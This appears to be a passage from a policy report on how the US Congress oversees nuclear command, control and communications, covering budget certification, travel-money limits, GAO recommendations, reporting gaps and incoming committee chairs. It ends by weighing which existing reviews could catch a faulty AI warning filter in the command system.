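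The House has considered a firmer arrangement for another shared system, the satellites and receivers that give military units their position and the time. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would replace that system's oversight council with one official in charge. Each year the official would certify that each service's budget fully funded the receivers and ground equipment, or tell Congress that it did not. A service secretary whose budget fell short could spend no more than 90% of that year's travel money. The committee complained that receivers keep arriving on a different schedule from the satellites because the services give them low priority, as also happened with the bomber terminals.

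If STRATCOM controlled the whole budget, it would need a large buying staff and might neglect the needs of conventional forces, which also use many of the satellites and radios. Certification would avoid both problems because the services would keep the money, but they could no longer underfund a link quietly. However, the certifying official might hesitate to declare a shortfall, since the official would work for the defense secretary, who approves the same budgets.

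### Congress's tools

Hearings produce public admissions more often than changes. In March 2026, Representative Salud Carbajal pressed Admiral Correll on how STRATCOM was managing the limited supply of missiles for testing. Defense Daily's *Sentinel Delays Keep Pressure On Aging Minuteman III, STRATCOM Says* reports that Correll acknowledged the difficulties. But Correll commands the missiles and does not buy them, so he could not shorten the Sentinel delays.

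When Congress **withholds funds** to obtain a plan or report, it usually holds back travel money, because cutting a programme's own budget would delay the equipment Congress wants. This has worked poorly, as the wait for the Looking Glass plan showed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026) lists other travel limits in the Senate's 2027 bill. One would hold back 15% of the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress receives a strategy for maintaining the Minuteman III, which the 2026 act had already required. Another is meant to obtain an independent report on space-based interceptors.

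The 2026 act repeated the previous year's demand for annual briefings on a commission's nuclear recommendations, and this time made some spending conditional on the briefings starting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both chambers' 2027 bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The number of travel limits suggests that Congress has trouble getting reports it has already ordered.

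**Required reports** give Congress its regular overview. The main one, issued every two years, sets out the plan for warheads, factories, delivery systems and the command system, with a ten-year cost estimate. The House committee's bill would require it every four years, starting in 2027, and shorten the cost estimate to the five years covered by the Pentagon's budget plan. The Senate committee would keep the two-year cycle until 2033 and ask for a cost estimate that runs to the end of modernisation.

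A five-year estimate would leave out much of the cost of nuclear command. A 2027 report would cover costs only to around 2032, before the E-4C contract ends in 2036 and the E-6B retires in 2038. Congress would still have CBO's ten-year estimates, but CBO builds them from the departments' own long-range plans, and its work could become harder if the departments published less.

The Pentagon's ten-year estimate has also been incomplete. In June 2014, GAO found that the Pentagon had counted the development of the new bomber and the new land-based missile as costing nothing in its $264 billion estimate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon also left out the main assumptions behind the plan for nuclear command.

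**GAO reviews** are the strongest of the four tools because the auditors can read classified papers and interview programme staff. Congress can also have GAO check other reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes an act that required the Air Force to report an aircraft programme's costs in six-month steps and update them twice a year, and had GAO judge whether the report was good enough. No similar requirement covers the command system as a whole.

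### What became of GAO's advice

GAO can make recommendations to the Pentagon but cannot order it to act. The Pentagon says whether it agrees with each recommendation, which stays open until GAO is satisfied with the response or stops pursuing it. The Pentagon agreed with all four recommendations in the table, which are those specifically about NC3 in GAO's reviews of nuclear oversight from 2017 to 2021.

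| Published | What GAO asked for | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Measures, milestones and risks for the fixes that a 2015 Pentagon review had called for | Done in July 2018 | 9 months |
| November 2018 | Updated guidance on who oversees NC3 | Open | More than 7 years |
| November 2018 | Agreed ways for the oversight groups to work together | Open | More than 7 years |
| March 2020 | Complete, current information on the same fixes | Closed after an update in September 2025 | 5½ years |

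The fastest improvement required only new guidance. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) found that the Pentagon's chief information officer was tracking fixes on an internal spreadsheet that listed no measures of progress, deadlines or risks. The office then wrote new guidance and began collecting updates every quarter.

The two open recommendations, from GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018), are harder because they require the Pentagon to settle who answers to whom. GAO made them the year STRATCOM took its lead role, when the oversight council's rules still described the old arrangement. The Pentagon issued a new directive on NC3 in May 2023. That November, officials told GAO they were still updating other guidance, and GAO has posted no progress since. The Pentagon may have done more without telling GAO, but the dispute over Looking Glass suggests the lines of responsibility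 are still unclear.

GAO closed the recommendation in its *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2020) after judging that the Pentagon had met the recommendation's intent, though not by making the exact change GAO asked for. The Pentagon had moved NC3 issues into new oversight arrangements, including a periodic report to Congress on "some" NC3 purchases.

Reorganisation can also make a recommendation obsolete. In 2014 the defense secretary set up a senior group to oversee the nuclear forces, and in 2018 GAO asked the Pentagon to explain how that group would work with the other groups. The Pentagon had not fully done so when it replaced the group in January 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) made the same request about the replacement, but by the time the Pentagon answered in 2022, it had replaced that group too. The Pentagon then set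 out the new body's role in writing, and GAO has closed all four of its 2021 recommendations as implemented.

Closing a recommendation mostly means that better guidance exists, and is little indication of whether equipment arrives sooner. The Pentagon's 2015 review of nuclear command made 13 recommendations, and six years later officials had closed eight and proposed closing four more.

GAO has had less success with its general advice on buying weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has so far carried out almost none of the recommendations from three reviews since 2022, which urged it to develop weapons in small steps and test them with users early. The Pentagon began overhauling its buying rules in November 2025. Its new emphasis on flexibility could help programmes move faster, but it could also leave auditors with fewer fixed targets to measure them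 against.

### What weakens the checks

Secrecy hinders public debate more than it hinders GAO. The auditors finished their 2017 review as a classified report in August and published an unclassified version two months later. For the 2020 review, the gap was five months. Congress could read the full reports, but outside experts could not, so they had little chance to spot a mistake or a question the auditors had missed.

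Small programmes get less scrutiny because the rules cover big ones. GAO's yearly assessment covers 104 of the costliest programmes, while nuclear command has about 250 systems, and the Nunn-McCurdy law applies only to major programmes. Suppose the Pentagon buys 50 radios, terminals and computer systems for $200 million each. If each overran by 30%, the total would rise from $10 billion to $13 billion without triggering a Nunn-McCurdy notice. A single $10 billion programme with the same percentage overrun would be in critical breach.

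The single budget category could reveal such cost growth, but only if someone sets a baseline for all of NC3 and, unlike CBO, separates overruns from new purchases.

Programmes on the faster prototyping route can also go without a full baseline. According to GAO, the Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 most expensive of them, and 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology.

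**Money outside the yearly bills** gives Congress fewer chances to intervene. In an ordinary year, appropriators can check how a programme used its last instalment before approving the next. Reconciliation provides the money all at once. For 2026 the Pentagon counted on reconciliation for nearly three-quarters of its planned funding for missile warning and tracking from space.

The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money to contracts or other obligations almost a year after Congress approved it. It added that stopgap bills do not extend programmes funded this way. This problem should shrink in 2027. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said on 5 December that the administration was not considering reconciliation as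 its route next year, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. He spoke of "different vehicles" but did not abandon the $1.5 trillion target.

**Operating costs** have become harder to follow. Until December 2025 the services had to review each major weapon system every five years and report to Congress if its operating and support costs had grown by 25% over the latest independent estimate or 50% over the original one. The service then had to offer a plan to cut the costs or certify that national security required them. The 2026 defence act removed cost growth from these reports.

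GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), the last in a series of reviews ordered by Congress, reports critical cost growth in 14 of the 36 systems reviewed in 2023 and 2024. All 14 belonged to the Army or the Navy. The Air Force, which holds most of the command system, reported none. This does not prove that its costs were under control, because in 2023 the services could not calculate growth for three systems that had no earlier estimate.

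One common cause of the growth was keeping equipment in service longer than planned. The Pentagon is now doing that with the Minuteman III and the E-6B, and will probably have to do it with the E-4B. This was therefore a bad time for Congress to give up a review that warned it about operating costs, though it can still ask for the figures. Most small NC3 systems probably never had such a review.

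The White House may also slow Congress's access to information. President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and to work with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Contractors hold much of what Congress would want to know about a late satellite or a piece of AI software.

### New committee chairs in January

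The November 2026 election will change who uses these tools. Adam Smith is likely to lead the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed its Senate counterpart, according to The National's *Who's in and who's out of US foreign policy circles* (2026), though neither appointment is final. Smith plans to bring back an oversight and investigations subcommittee, according to Defense Daily's *Dems' Big Night Set To Reshape Top Defense Committee Spots*. Legal 500 expects close scrutiny of the contracts and investments the Pentagon made in the administration's first two years, which would include the Boeing satellite contract and the early orders for tracking satellites.

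WSHU's *Democratic victories in House, Senate mean new leadership roles for CT lawmakers* (2026) names Rosa DeLauro as the probable chair of House Appropriations and Jim Himes as the front-runner to chair House Intelligence. Himes's committee could matter for AI because software that summarises intelligence may influence nuclear planners even if it is not part of the command system.

Congress is also losing experience. Deb Fischer, the Nebraska Republican who chairs the Senate's Strategic Forces Subcommittee, will lose that post when Republicans lose their majority. Mike Turner, a former House Intelligence chair, lost his seat, as did Rob Wittman, another senior Republican on House Armed Services. Mitch McConnell is retiring, and Lindsey Graham died in July. New members and staff will need time to learn a subject that is mostly classified.

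The new chairs may not turn to nuclear command soon. The war with Iran will probably come first, and Smith's most public aim is a defence budget below $1 trillion. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, called passage of the 2027 defence act "a coin toss" in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*. If the act fails, the new committees will have to write the Senate's travel limits and reporting duties again.

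### Who would notice a faulty model

Public records give no office the specific job of finding faulty AI in the command system. Several existing checks might catch some faults.

| Check | Fault it could find | Fault it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Officers comparing sensors | A false alarm in one channel | A real missile that software had discarded |
| Yearly cyber assessment | Tampering with a model or its data | An honest error in a model nobody had touched |
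| "Failsafe" review | A path to an accidental or unauthorised launch | A fault that appeared after the review |
| Operational testing | Poor performance in realistic conditions | Failure in conditions nobody simulated |
| GAO review | Skipped tests, missing records, late fixes | The technical flaw itself |

The cyber assessment has the advantage of happening every year. Congress also strengthened cyber defences in the 2024 act, which told the Pentagon to base its protection of NC3 on known threats. But an assessor looking for intruders has no reason to question a warning filter that works as its developers left it and is bad at recognising a new missile.

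The failsafe review, which Congress ordered in the 2022 act and the Biden administration endorsed, is a closer precedent. It covered the warning system as well as the weapons, and its remit included cyberattack and other risks of unauthorised or inadvertent use. That remit would cover a learned filter that raised false alarms, but it might not cover one that missed real attacks, since the danger there is a failure to respond. The review was also a single exercise, and engineers may retrain a model many times afterwards.

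Operational testing comes closest to showing whether a model works. The Pentagon's test office approves and watches the services' tests of major systems and reports to Congress independently of the people buying them. The Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025, and the administration's proposed budget cut would shrink it further. There is no public evidence that the cuts have cancelled or weakened a test of AI in nuclear command, but they probably reduce the office's capacity to oversee one, because a learned model needs extra tests and needs them again each time it is retrained. Even at full strength, the office might never have overseen the testing of a small NC3 component.

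Some faults would show up in ordinary use. If a filter missed one rocket launch in 50, operators would need to compare its output with about 150 known launches for a 95% chance of catching at least one miss. Space launches worldwide would supply that many within a year. Routine comparison would not reveal a fault that occurred only with a new Russian missile or during a mass attack.

The best available check would probably be a review as broad as the failsafe review and as regular as the cyber assessment, done by people who do not work for the programme offices. The reviewers would first need a list of every machine-learning component in the command system, including those inside products bought for other purposes. The yearly NC3 budget assessment would be a natural place to require this list. The Pentagon would have good reason to classify it, since it would show an enemy where to attack,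 but the armed services committees could still read it.
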